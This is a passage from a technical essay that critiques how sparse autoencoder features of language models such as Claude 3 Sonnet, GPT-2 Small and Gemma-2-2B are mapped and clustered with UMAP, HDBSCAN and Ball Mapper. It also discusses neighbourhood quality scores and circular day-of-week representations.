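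But different directions can have small angles between them without close superposition. Suppose the network has a direction $\mathbf{u}$ for base64 and a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{e}$ for "the current token is a digit". An SAE might learn $\mathbf{u}$ as its letter feature and $\mathbf{u} + 0.3\,\mathbf{e}$, scaled to length one, as its digit feature. These two features have a cosine of 0.96 and would almost certainly sit together on a map, even though the network's own two directions are perpendicular. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues suggest that features for a token in a context might form a two-dimensional family, indexed by the token and the context.

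One way to test these accounts would be to subtract the letter feature's decoder vector from the digit feature's and add the difference to the model's activations on text other than base64. If this made the model less likely to predict digits there too, a separate digit direction would be the better explanation. If it had an effect only in base64, the team's account of closely packed specific features would be more plausible.

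The number of dots in a clump is not much help either, since the number of base64 features went from one to three to many as the researchers enlarged the dictionary. Some of the clustering may also come from the text. The team trained an SAE on a transformer with randomised weights, and it learned many features that fire on a single token, which fits the hypothesis that SAEs pick up the structure of the dataset as well as the network's. Mapping those features with the same settings would show how much clustering appears in an untrained network.

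### Three neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues moved from the one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Many features in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

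| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The team then picked individual features, found the features with the most similar decoder vectors in the three dictionaries, and mapped each neighbourhood. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, were near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County were further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further still. Anthropic's public summary also lists the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's *Vertigo*, which is set in the city.

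The neighbourhood of an immunology feature has several distinct clusters. One covers weakened immune systems. Specific diseases, then immune responses, then organ systems lie in one direction from it, while the microscopic parts of the immune system and techniques such as vaccination lie in another. A cluster for immunity in the legal or social sense is well apart from all of these, and may be in the neighbourhood because of the shared word.

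The neighbourhood of an inner-conflict feature has no clean clusters, but its regions have different themes. Features for balancing trade-offs are near features for opposing principles and legal conflict, while features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are farther away.

The Golden Gate neighbourhood also contains an example of splitting, in which a San Francisco feature in the dictionary of one million features becomes two in the dictionary of four million and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features here that seem to be new rather than refinements, since none of the nearest features in the smallest dictionary seems related to them. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the open model Llama-3.1-8B, has a similar case. Its larger dictionary has a feature that fires only on Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller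 ones is a general feature for historical movements.

A critical review, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried to count how often features carry over from the smallest dictionary to the largest. It searched the safety-related features Anthropic listed from the largest for counterparts to the 22 listed from the smallest, and found only 7. This count is probably an underestimate because, as a commenter pointed out, the published lists may leave out many relevant features.

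How many dots a subject gets also depends on the text used to train the SAE. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary is more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency in the text reaches a threshold slightly below one over the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, the threshold is roughly one in 12 million. Rarer concepts are often missing. The model can name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. The count of eleven San Francisco features may therefore depend as much on how often people write about San Francisco as on how the model represents it.

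### Does distance follow meaning?

Templeton and colleagues conclude from the Golden Gate neighbourhood that "distance in decoder space maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". The nearest neighbours are good evidence for this, because a random handful of the almost 12 million live features would hardly ever include two San Francisco landmarks. The team also found related features around each of the three features they discuss.

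The evidence is weaker further out. The bridge and the Isle of Skye are both tourist attractions, but so are many other places in the dictionary, and readers who know that two features are neighbours can usually think of some connection. The team adds that the match is often "interesting and unexpected", which makes the claim even harder to refute. They could have tested it by showing raters the bridge feature alongside features at different distances, mixed with random ones, without saying which was which.

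The claim also suggests that related concepts should lie close together. The team didn't test this, because they started from neighbours and looked for relations between them. It doesn't always hold. In the larger of two dictionaries, most of the features that detect words starting with "a" were almost perpendicular to one another.

*Llama Scope* provides one of the missing baselines, a comparison with random directions. Its researchers started with a feature for events that harmed humanity, used cosine similarity to select 36 features from three dictionaries, and mapped them with UMAP. All 36 concern wars, pandemics, natural disasters or something similar, and the least similar pair has a cosine of 0.28. The researchers also drew random directions in the same number of dimensions, 4,096. The most similar pair had a cosine of only 0.09 among 32,768 random directions and 0.10 among 131,072.

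This rules out the possibility that the neighbourhood is just the closest part of a random dictionary. But it's a weak test, because trained features may share a common component that raises all their cosines. A comparison with random pairs from the same dictionary would be stricter. The baseline also concerns only geometry, and *Llama Scope* warns that cosine similarity doesn't directly measure similarity of meaning.

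Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, come closer to testing meaning. For six features at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, they compared the nearest neighbours by decoder cosine with the nearest by description, using a text-embedding model to compare automatically generated descriptions. The three nearest by decoder cosine are a mixed bag:

| Feature | Three nearest by decoder cosine |
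|---|---|
| Quality or suitability | Approval; improvement; "best" or "optimal" |
| People named Robert | Smoking and health; the name "Robert"; the word "once" |
| Competition and achievements | Structured data; vehicle crashes; serum levels |

The quality feature's neighbours are clearly related to it. One of the Robert feature's neighbours is almost a duplicate, and the other two have no obvious connection. None of the competition feature's neighbours seems related to it. Decoder neighbours did tend to have similar nonlocality, a measure of how widely a feature's activation depends on the preceding text.

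Six features are too few to estimate a general rate, and the automatic descriptions may be wrong. The Gemma dictionary also appears to be far smaller than Anthropic's. A feature for people named Robert might have dozens of closely related features in a dictionary of 34 million but none in a small one, where its second-nearest neighbour could be little closer than a random feature. Both results could be right, and readers would need the cosine similarities to tell how close the features in a given neighbourhood are.

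*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defends the use of decoder vectors, arguing that decoder cosine captures the relationships in meaning that matter for interpretation, while encoder vectors act mainly as gates that determine when a feature fires. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high decoder cosine shows only that two features write in similar directions. The features may never fire on the same tokens, and neither has to affect the other. These positions are compatible if "related" features are those with similar effects on the activation vector, which is how Bricken and colleagues explain their clusters.

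### Labels from the strongest activations

Readers judge whether two neighbours are related by their labels, which mostly describe the text that activates each feature most strongly. For each feature, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating examples fitted the label. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the strongest examples were essentially all about the bridge, but weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

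*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the Golden Gate Bridge label is misleading. It estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, and that the median example is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own scoring. A commenter replied that strong activations should count for more because removing them harms the model's predictions more. Templeton and colleagues make much the same argument.

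How well the label fits depends heavily on how the activations are weighted. Suppose 10% of a feature's activations are about the bridge and have strength 10, while the other 90% have strength 1. The bridge then accounts for 10% of the activations, 53% of their total strength and 92% of their total squared strength, so the label is poor by the first measure and very good by the last.

Steering also supports the label at high strengths. When the team held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This shows the direction's effect far beyond its normal range, but it doesn't explain the weak activations.

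A feature has one decoder vector for all its activations, strong and weak, so its position on the map applies equally to the uses its label describes and those it leaves out. The Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Part of its closeness to the Alcatraz feature may therefore arise because both features fire on some of the same text, rather than because the model relates two separate concepts. Two neighbours with unrelated labels might also share many weak activations. A fairer comparison would sample text from each feature's whole range of activations and show how often the samples fit its label.

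### Whole dictionaries and chosen neighbourhoods

A map of a whole dictionary isn't built around a chosen topic, so it can reveal families of features that nobody was looking for. If the base64 features form an island among 20,992 features, UMAP has separated them from everything else the SAEs learned without anyone choosing base64 in advance. Such a map can also mislead on a large scale. A map of Anthropic's largest dictionary would have nearly two dead features for every live one, unless the researchers removed the dead ones first.

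In a neighbourhood map, the researcher chooses features by their decoder cosine with one starting feature. If they all share a theme, that is evidence about decoder cosine, not about UMAP. The map can add only how the chosen features are arranged relative to one another.

Selection also changes the neighbour graph. The Isle of Skye feature's nearest neighbours in the full dictionary are probably other places in Scotland. If the selection leaves those out, UMAP links the feature to ones that remain, which are mostly about California. Features near the edge of a neighbourhood are especially likely to have links they wouldn't have in a map of the whole dictionary.

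Features that are close to the starting feature are also not necessarily close to one another. Two features that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the starting feature can have any cosine from −0.5 to 1 with each other. The legal immunity cluster could therefore be far from the vaccine features in activation space, or the layout could have created most of the gap on the map. The cosines between the two groups would show which is true.

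UMAP keeps more of the difference between strong and weak links when a map has few points. In a map of 36 features with n_neighbors at 15, Damrich and Hamprecht's formula gives a target similarity of roughly 0.64 for a link of full weight and 0.22 for a link with a weight of 0.16. In a dictionary of thousands of features, both targets would be close to 1. Distances on a neighbourhood map can therefore reflect the order of the cosines better than distances on a whole-dictionary map, although they still don't show how large the cosines are. With only 36 features, a researcher could print all 630 cosines beside the map.

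## Clusters in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, checked against the original space

Bricken and colleagues ran HDBSCAN on UMAP's output. Another team, studying the open models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, ran HDBSCAN on the decoder vectors with cosine distance and used UMAP only to draw the result. This team's clusters therefore describe the original space and don't depend on the map.

### How HDBSCAN sorts the features

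HDBSCAN first measures how isolated each feature is by its core distance, which is the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour. The team set $m$ to 3 for at least some runs. HDBSCAN then replaces the distance between two features with the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances.

Next, HDBSCAN gradually lowers a distance threshold and breaks groups apart by cutting every connection longer than the threshold. A break counts as a split only if both parts have at least a minimum number of members (also 3 here), and smaller fragments drop out. HDBSCAN keeps the groups that persist best as the threshold falls and labels every feature outside them as noise.

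HDBSCAN can label a feature as noise even when it has a very close neighbor. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.95 with each other and at most 0.2 with anything else. Their cosine distance is 0.05, but each has a core distance of at least 0.8, so HDBSCAN treats them as at least 0.8 apart. They also can't form a cluster by themselves, because the minimum cluster size is three.

Some of the team's clusters are easy to interpret. One in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small has 17 features for compass directions, with separate features for "northern", "southern" and "Western". One in layer 5 has five features for different senses of "side". Others contain features for senses of "point" or for days of the week. But the cluster numbers in layer 5 go up to at least 1,296 and the team describes only a handful, so we don't know how many of the rest are as easy to interpret.

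The compass cluster seems better described as feature splitting, since its units respond to different words. The team suggests that it may instead be one feature that the SAE has spread over several units.

Most features didn't fall into any cluster. In Gemma 2 2B, HDBSCAN labeled more than 90% of the features as noise in every layer. In GPT-2 Small, it assigned at best about 35% of features to clusters, in layer 4, and under some settings it left more than 90% of the last layer's features unassigned. The team had hoped that unhelpful features, such as those that fire on start-of-text and end-of-text markers, would end up in the noise. With noise rates this high, the noise label is weak evidence about whether a feature is useful.

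The two models' rates aren't directly comparable either, because the GPT-2 dictionaries have 32 features per dimension (24,576 features in 768 dimensions), while the Gemma dictionaries have about 7.

### Plotting only the assigned features

The team left off its maps the features that HDBSCAN labeled as noise, which were about 16,000 of the 24,576 in GPT-2 Small's best layer and at least 14,700 of the 16,384 in each layer of Gemma. The remaining features are the ones HDBSCAN found in dense groups, so a map of them will tend to show dense groups even if most of the dictionary has none.

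Leaving out the points that HDBSCAN labels as noise can also create gaps in the map. For example, a sparse chain of navigation features might connect a group of compass-direction features to a group of polar-expedition features. If HDBSCAN labels the chain as noise, the map shows two separate groups.

Leaving features out also changes the neighbour graph, as it does in Anthropic's neighbourhood maps. A compass feature's 14 links can all go to features in its own cluster, but a "side" feature has only four others in its cluster. At least ten of its links must go to features outside the cluster, so the cluster's position depends partly on which other features the filter kept.

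A fairer picture would include every feature, with the noise in grey. Running the same procedure on random directions would also help, because HDBSCAN can pick up chance groups when the minimum cluster size is only three.

Maps of whole dictionaries sometimes show no clusters. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied UMAP to decoder vectors from two models of gene activity, Geneformer and scGPT, and got "structureless point clouds". The paper attributes this to the directions being nearly perpendicular, with an average pairwise cosine of 0.0007. But an average that low doesn't rule out clusters. If 4,096 features formed groups of five, with cosines of 0.9 within each group and 0 between groups, the average would be $4 \times 0.9/4095 \approx 0.0009$, and UMAP would show the groups clearly. The cosine between each feature and its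 nearest neighbour would be a better guide.

### Do neighbouring layers have similar maps?

The clustering team noticed that maps of nearby layers look alike, even though each layer has its own separately trained SAE. In GPT-2 Small they grouped layers 1–3 and 4–6, and possibly 7–9. In Gemma-2-2B they grouped layers 4–5, 11–14 and 19–22.

Some resemblance is to be expected because much of the residual stream passes through each layer unchanged. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that activation vectors at adjacent layers are relatively similar, and more so in larger models.

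Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared the features themselves, using the same family of GPT-2 Small SAEs. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated the activations of every pair of features in adjacent layers. Some features persist across many layers. For example, a feature for panic and anxiety has a close match in each successive layer from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

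Most features don't have such a match. At a threshold of 0.95, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. To check whether the next layer's SAE had merely missed the features that disappeared, Balcells and colleagues searched the part of that layer's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and found no sign of them.

These results are consistent with the layers' maps looking alike, because a correlation of 0.95 is a strict requirement and a family of features can persist while its members change. In one group that Balcells and colleagues traced, a layer 2 feature detects the word "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a layer 4 feature specialises in evidence in court. Both layers' maps could have an "evidence" island in roughly the same place. The layers plausibly share families of features, but the resemblance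 between their maps doesn't show that their dictionaries contain the same features.

A researcher can compare the layers without a map because their residual streams have the same coordinates. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) matches each feature to the feature in another layer whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. They could match the features this way and count how often two features in the same cluster have matches that also share a cluster. Repeating the count with shuffled cluster labels would give the rate expected by chance.

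Researchers disagree about how well this kind of matching works. *Analyze Feature Flow* found decoder cosine valuable, while Balcells and colleagues found it less useful on its own. Decoder cosine can also miss how one layer's features produce the next layer's, because two features that each have a low cosine with a later feature can still activate it together (*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*).

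### Ball Mapper

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer, a tool that covers 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 features per layer. The clustering team drew only one kind of picture, but this tool shows a UMAP map next to a graph made by Ball Mapper, a method that groups points in the original space without having to fit their distances into a plane.

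Dłotko (2019), in *Ball mapper*, gives a simple procedure:

1. Choose a radius.
2. Take the first point that isn't yet in any ball, and draw a ball of that radius around it.
3. Repeat until every point is in at least one ball.
4. Draw each ball as a node, and join two nodes if some data point lies in both balls.

For six points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, the result depends on both the radius and which point comes first.

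| Radius | First centre | Points in each ball | Joined nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | {0, 1}, {1, 2, 3}, {7, 8} | The first two |
| 4.5 | 0 | {0, 1, 2, 3}, {3, 7, 8} | Both |
| 4.5 | 8 | {7, 8}, {0, 1, 2, 3} | None |

Ball Mapper with a fixed radius keeps information about absolute distances that UMAP discards. With a radius of 0.3 in cosine distance, a feature whose neighbours have cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 shares a ball with some of them. If those similarities were 0.08 to 0.09, each feature would be alone in its ball. UMAP can draw the same map in both cases.

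Yan and colleagues instead adapt the radius to the data. Their tool computes all the pairwise cosine distances and sets the initial radius at the "elbow", the point where the distribution of distances bends. It then repeatedly multiplies the radius by 0.9 until no node has more than five features. Two graphs that look alike may therefore have very different radii, and the reader needs to know both.

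The steps are also coarse for nearly perpendicular directions. A radius of 0.8 includes features with a cosine of at least 0.2 to the centre, while the next radius, 0.72, includes only those with at least 0.28. In the ordinary Gemma-2-2B dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues trained, the average cosine to the nearest neighbour was probably around 0.24, so this step alone could separate many features from their nearest neighbours.

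Two features in the same ball aren't necessarily similar, since both can be close to its centre without being close to each other. Features linked by a longer chain of overlapping balls can differ even more. Yan and colleagues show a chain that leads from computer science to mathematics, but the features at its two ends needn't have similar directions.

Other work on the method recommends caution about relying on a single graph. *Mapper-type algorithms for complex data and relations* (2021) advises computing the graph for a range of radii and with the points in different orders. *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* (2026) adds that the number of loops mostly reflects how densely the balls cover the data.

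Dłotko's remedy is to keep the same centres, increase the radius and see which gaps last. In a standard dataset of three iris species, one species stays separate at radii of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6 and joins the other two at 1.8.

### What the two views of Gemma-2-2B show

SAE Semantic Explorer plots only some of a layer's 65,000 features. The user loads a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories or 1,683 academic subjects. For each concept, the tool retrieves the features whose automatically generated explanations have a similarity above 0.5 to the concept word, measured with a text-embedding model.

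Choosing features by their explanations has one advantage over Anthropic's neighbourhood maps, where the researchers chose features by decoder cosine. If features explained as being about food also have similar directions, that is evidence of a link between direction and meaning. But a bad explanation can cause the search to miss a feature or include the wrong one. A search for "fox" consistently retrieves features about Fox News, with a wolf feature as the nearest neighbour in the same node.

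The clearest case of a UMAP error involves three features for "music album". Ball Mapper puts all three in one node. Two of them are each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP's layout distorts how close they are, so anyone using the map to find related features could miss the best match. We can't tell from one chosen example how often this happens, but such errors must be common, given how few of each point's nearest neighbours UMAP kept in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

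UMAP and Ball Mapper also give different pictures of whole layers. For the everyday concepts, UMAP shows a dense mass in the early layers, two large clusters in the middle layers, and a more integrated arrangement in the deepest. Ball Mapper shows many smaller clusters in the middle layers, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign of specialised groups that UMAP doesn't fully capture.

That may be right, but the limit of five features per node also makes small groups more likely. A tight family of 20 features needs at least four nodes, and some of those nodes can lose their connections as the radius shrinks. The tool retrieves different features at each layer, so part of the change between layers may come from the explanations. One could test the two-cluster picture by comparing cosine similarities across UMAP's gap with those inside each cluster, then raising the node limit to see whether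 Ball Mapper's smaller groups merge.

The tool can arrange the Ball Mapper nodes in two ways. In one, each node sits at the average UMAP position of its features, so the distances between nodes come from UMAP, though the links still come from the original space.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

Checking pairs by hand is practical for a few features. For a whole map, the usual scores compare each feature's nearest neighbours before and after the layout. *Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) uses one of them, trustworthiness, which Venna and Kaski introduced in 2001. For $n$ features and neighbourhoods of size $k$, it is

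$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} \big(r(i,j) - k\big).$$

The set $U_k(i)$ contains the false neighbours of feature $i$, which are the features among its $k$ nearest on the map but not in the original space. The rank $r(i,j)$ is $j$'s position in the list of $i$'s neighbours in the original space, nearest first, so a false neighbour from farther away receives a larger penalty.

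Continuity penalises the opposite error, true neighbours that the map has moved away:

$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in V_k(i)} \big(\hat r(i,j) - k\big).$$

Here $V_k(i)$ contains the missing neighbours, and $\hat r(i,j)$ is $j$'s rank on the map.

For a small example, put six features on a line in two groups of three, and let the layout move F next to A.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
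|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 11.2 | 13 |
| Position on the map | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 11.2 | −0.6 |

With $k = 1$, the factor in front of the sum is $2/48 = 1/24$. A and F are each other's nearest neighbours on the map, but each was the other's fifth-nearest in the original space. Each of these two errors adds $5 - 1 = 4$ to the sum, so trustworthiness is $1 - 8/24 = 0.67$. For continuity, A's true nearest neighbour, B, is second-nearest on the map, which adds 1, and F's true nearest neighbour, E, is fifth-nearest, which adds 4. Continuity is therefore $1 - 5/24 = 0.79$.

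Both scores have a maximum of 1, but a random layout gets about 0.5 when $k$ is small compared with $n$. High scores can also be misleading in a large dictionary. With 24,576 features and $k = 15$, trustworthiness is still 0.997 if every neighbour on the map is false and the false neighbours have an average original rank of 100, because rank 100 is very close to the top of a list of 24,575.

A count of shared neighbours is easier to interpret. *Exploring Urban Land Use Patterns by Pattern Mining and Unsupervised Learning* (2026) mapped 100 cities with 54 combinations of UMAP settings and seeds. Trustworthiness ranged from 0.854 to 0.914, but a corrected measure of overlap between each city's ten nearest neighbours before and after UMAP was only 0.516 to 0.597. The researchers grouped the cities in the original space and used UMAP only for display.

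Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, defend scores based on neighbourhoods and classes, and argue that critics of UMAP used inadequate measures. For superposition, though, neighbourhood scores have a serious limitation, because they don't measure how much features interfere. Multiplying every cosine by 0.1 cuts the interference by 90% but leaves the order of the neighbours and the map unchanged, so trustworthiness and continuity stay the same.

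### Scores that need labels

Neighbourhood scores don't show whether an error came from the neighbour graph or the layout. To tell these apart, van der Hoorn and colleagues score the graph alone, using labels for the groups they expect to see. A feature's precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to features with the same label. If its three links have weights of 1, 0.618 and 0.382, and only the last goes to a different label, its precision is $1.618/2 = 0.81$.

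Recall measures whether a feature is connected to the others with its label. Strict recall is the fraction of those features that it links to directly. Lenient recall also counts those it reaches through other features with the same label. For example, if a feature shares its label with four others and links directly to three, one of which links to the fourth, its strict recall is 3/4 and its lenient recall is 1.

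Van der Hoorn and colleagues used these scores on UMAP maps of 19,029 nerve-fibre paths in the brain. One map showed a class in two pieces with another class between them. Its lenient recall was very high, so the graph connected the class and the layout had split it. A second run with the same settings drew it in one piece. Another class appeared in many fragments and had a recall near 0. The graph caused this fragmentation, probably because n_neighbors was too small.

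Feature dictionaries don't come with labels, so measuring precision requires choosing some. Labels from running HDBSCAN on the same cosines almost guarantee high precision, and the score doesn't cover the features that HDBSCAN left unclustered. Categories based on text explanations are more independent, but they may not match the geometry, so low precision may mean only that the model doesn't group features as people do.

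Precision and recall also ignore the arrangement of the groups. Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, measure this with the angle at which one class appears from a point in another. For a point $i$ in one class and two points $j$ and $k$ in a different class, let $\theta_X$ be the angle at $i$ in the original space and $\theta_Y$ the angle on the map. The index is the average of

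$$(\cos\theta_X - \cos\theta_Y)^2$$

over many such triples, and lower is better.

Unlike the neighbourhood scores, this index depends on the size of the cosines. Suppose the features are unit vectors, and feature $i$ is perpendicular to $j$ and $k$, which have a cosine of $c$ with each other. Then $\cos\theta_X$ is $(1+c)/2$. If the map places $j$ and $k$ close together and far from $i$, so that they are 5° apart as seen from $i$, $\cos\theta_Y$ is 0.996. The penalty is about 0.002 when $c = 0.9$ and about 0.20 when $c = 0.09$. The penalty for drawing features as a tight clump would therefore be much higher if they overlap only weakly.

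Gunaratne and colleagues compared the index with seven other cluster scores on 19 datasets, and only the index always ranked a random layout last. However, it doesn't always detect how well a map separates clusters, and large classes dominate it. In a dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions, the endpoints of any three also form a triangle with angles near 60°, and no flat map can reproduce this for every triple. A raw value means little without the value for a random layout of the same features.

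### Repeated runs and disturbed data

None of these scores shows whether another run would give a different picture, and neither does the loss. Damrich and Hamprecht found that the loss hardly changed across seven seeds, although changing the seed could alter the picture substantially.

*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. The researchers aligned the maps by rotating, flipping and rescaling them, then compared them. On some datasets, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. They suggest plotting each point at its median position over many runs and colouring it by how much it moves between runs.

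They also found that UMAP runs with different seeds can agree on false structure. For points drawn from a single three-dimensional Gaussian, which has no clusters, 1,000 runs gave almost identical maps, all with the same false patches of high and low density, because UMAP was fitting random variation in that one sample.

Their remedy is to add a little noise to the data or leave out some of the points before each run. Adding 1% or 5% noise weakened the false patterns and had little effect on the usual quality scores.

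This test should work well for decoder vectors. In 768 dimensions, adding independent noise of length 0.1 to two of them causes a random shift of about 0.005 in their cosine. In a random dictionary of 4,096 features, the cosines of the nearest and fifteenth-nearest neighbours differ by only 0.03, so the noise would reorder many of the neighbours in between. A family with cosines of 0.5 would keep its members if everything else in the dictionary were below 0.15. The test can't show whether such a family has a shared meaning, and a false cluster caused by the SAE's training could also survive it.

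### A map with nothing to find

A map of random directions, made with the same settings, shows how much apparent structure UMAP produces by itself. The random set should have the same number of directions and dimensions as the real dictionary and go through the same processing steps, including any HDBSCAN filter.

*Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) turns this idea into a test of individual points. For each cell, scDEED lists the distances on the map to the nearest half of the other cells, once in order of closeness in the original space and once in order of closeness on the map. The correlation between the two lists is the cell's reliability score. scDEED then shuffles each gene's values across cells, maps the shuffled data, and computes the scores again. It classifies a cell as dubious if its score from the real data falls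 within the lowest 5% of the shuffled scores.

On a published t-SNE map of 24,985 cells from the freshwater animal *Hydra*, the test marked 4.77% of the cells as dubious. One type of neuron appeared in two separate clusters, one of which was marked dubious. The two clusters had almost the same gene activity, and they merged when the researchers changed t-SNE's neighbourhood size.

For a dictionary, one could shuffle each coordinate across the features and rescale the vectors to length one. This is stricter than using random directions, because it largely preserves any component that all the features share. However, the neighbourhood would have to be much smaller than half the dictionary. Half of a GPT-2 Small dictionary is 12,288 features, so misplacing a family of five would hardly affect the correlation.

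A baseline without clusters can expose false positives, but a method may also miss clusters that exist. In *Melodic contour does not cluster*, Cornelissen, Zuidema and colleagues (2026) looked for clusters in the shapes of melodies by checking whether the distribution of pairwise distances had more than one peak. They first checked this method for both errors, using one artificial dataset with five clear clusters and another with none.

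The test missed all five clusters in the original space. It found them when the researchers used distances from a ten-dimensional UMAP projection, and it correctly found none in the other dataset. But with one of their eight ways of representing melodies, it also reported clusters in the data that had none.

So a calculation in the original space isn't automatically better than one that uses UMAP. This test would be a poor choice for a dictionary, because even if every GPT-2 Small feature belonged to a family of 17, pairs from the same family would make up only 0.07% of all pairs. A researcher could instead plant families with known cosines among random directions and run the whole procedure on them. If HDBSCAN labels a planted family of five as noise, then its failure to find a similar family in the real dictionary is little evidence that none exists.

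## Days of the week: features arranged in a circle

In some groups of features, how the features are arranged matters as well as which ones belong. The days of the week are the best-known example. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 Small and the open model Mistral 7B represent the seven days around a circle in calendar order, and the twelve months around another.

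A circle needs two dimensions, but many two-dimensional features are really two simpler ones combined. Engels and colleagues exclude a feature if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent (roughly like latitude and longitude) or that never occur together (like breeds of dog, if each has its own direction). A circle is not excluded, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values, and the two coordinates always occur together.

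### From a cluster to a circle

Engels and colleagues grouped the SAE's decoder vectors by cosine similarity, which gave 1,000 clusters for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They then ran text through the model and rebuilt each activation vector using only the features in one cluster, skipping tokens on which none of those features fired. They applied PCA to the rebuilt vectors and plotted pairs of components.

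The clustering step found the group of weekday features but not their order. The order appears most clearly in the PCA plots of the rebuilt vectors, where each dot is a token in the text rather than a feature. PCA on the decoder vectors also gives the right order, but much less clearly. The weekday features tend to fire on several days with different strengths, and only the rebuilt vectors include those strengths.

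The circle usually appears in the second and third components. The first measures how strongly the group fires, so the full shape is closer to a cone. A reader who plotted only the first two components could miss the circle.

The team also scored every cluster on how hard it was to split into simpler features. Out of 1,000 clusters, the one for days of the week ranked 9th, the one for months ranked 28th, and the one for years of the twentieth century ranked 15th. The scores therefore help narrow the search, but someone still had to look at the plots.

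### Does the model use the circle?

To test this, Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 Small has both circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

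They then intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the day's token, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer towards the answer for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. In Mistral, the plane they had found by clustering SAE features worked nearly as well as one fitted to the task.

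The intervention shows that the model reads the day from the circle, but not that it adds by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, when asked for the month six months after August, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February instead of moving around a circle. When they copied the intermediate result of "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. The sum forms at layer 18, on the last token of the question, but no reliable circle appears on that token until layers 22 to 25. These results fit the earlier interventions, which changed the day before the model had added anything to it.

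The space between two days on the circle also seems to have no meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Monday towards Sunday, and suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Pushing a day halfway to its neighbour changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

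They also moved the day's activation steadily around the circle at layer 2. The output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Their measure of sensitivity is an imperfect guide to which activations are normal for the model, but the results for time of day don't depend on it.

Gupta and colleagues determined the order of the days from distances in the full space, not from a plot. They averaged the activation vectors for each day and found the shortest round trip through the seven averages, which followed calendar order. Seven points allow $6!/2 = 360$ different round trips, so this would be unlikely to happen by chance.

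### What UMAP does with a ring of seven

Suppose seven decoder vectors share a direction $\mathbf{u}$ and differ only in their position on a ring:

$$\mathbf{d}_k = \sqrt{0.8}\,\mathbf{u} + \sqrt{0.2}\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\,\mathbf{v} + \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\,\mathbf{w}\right), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 6,$$

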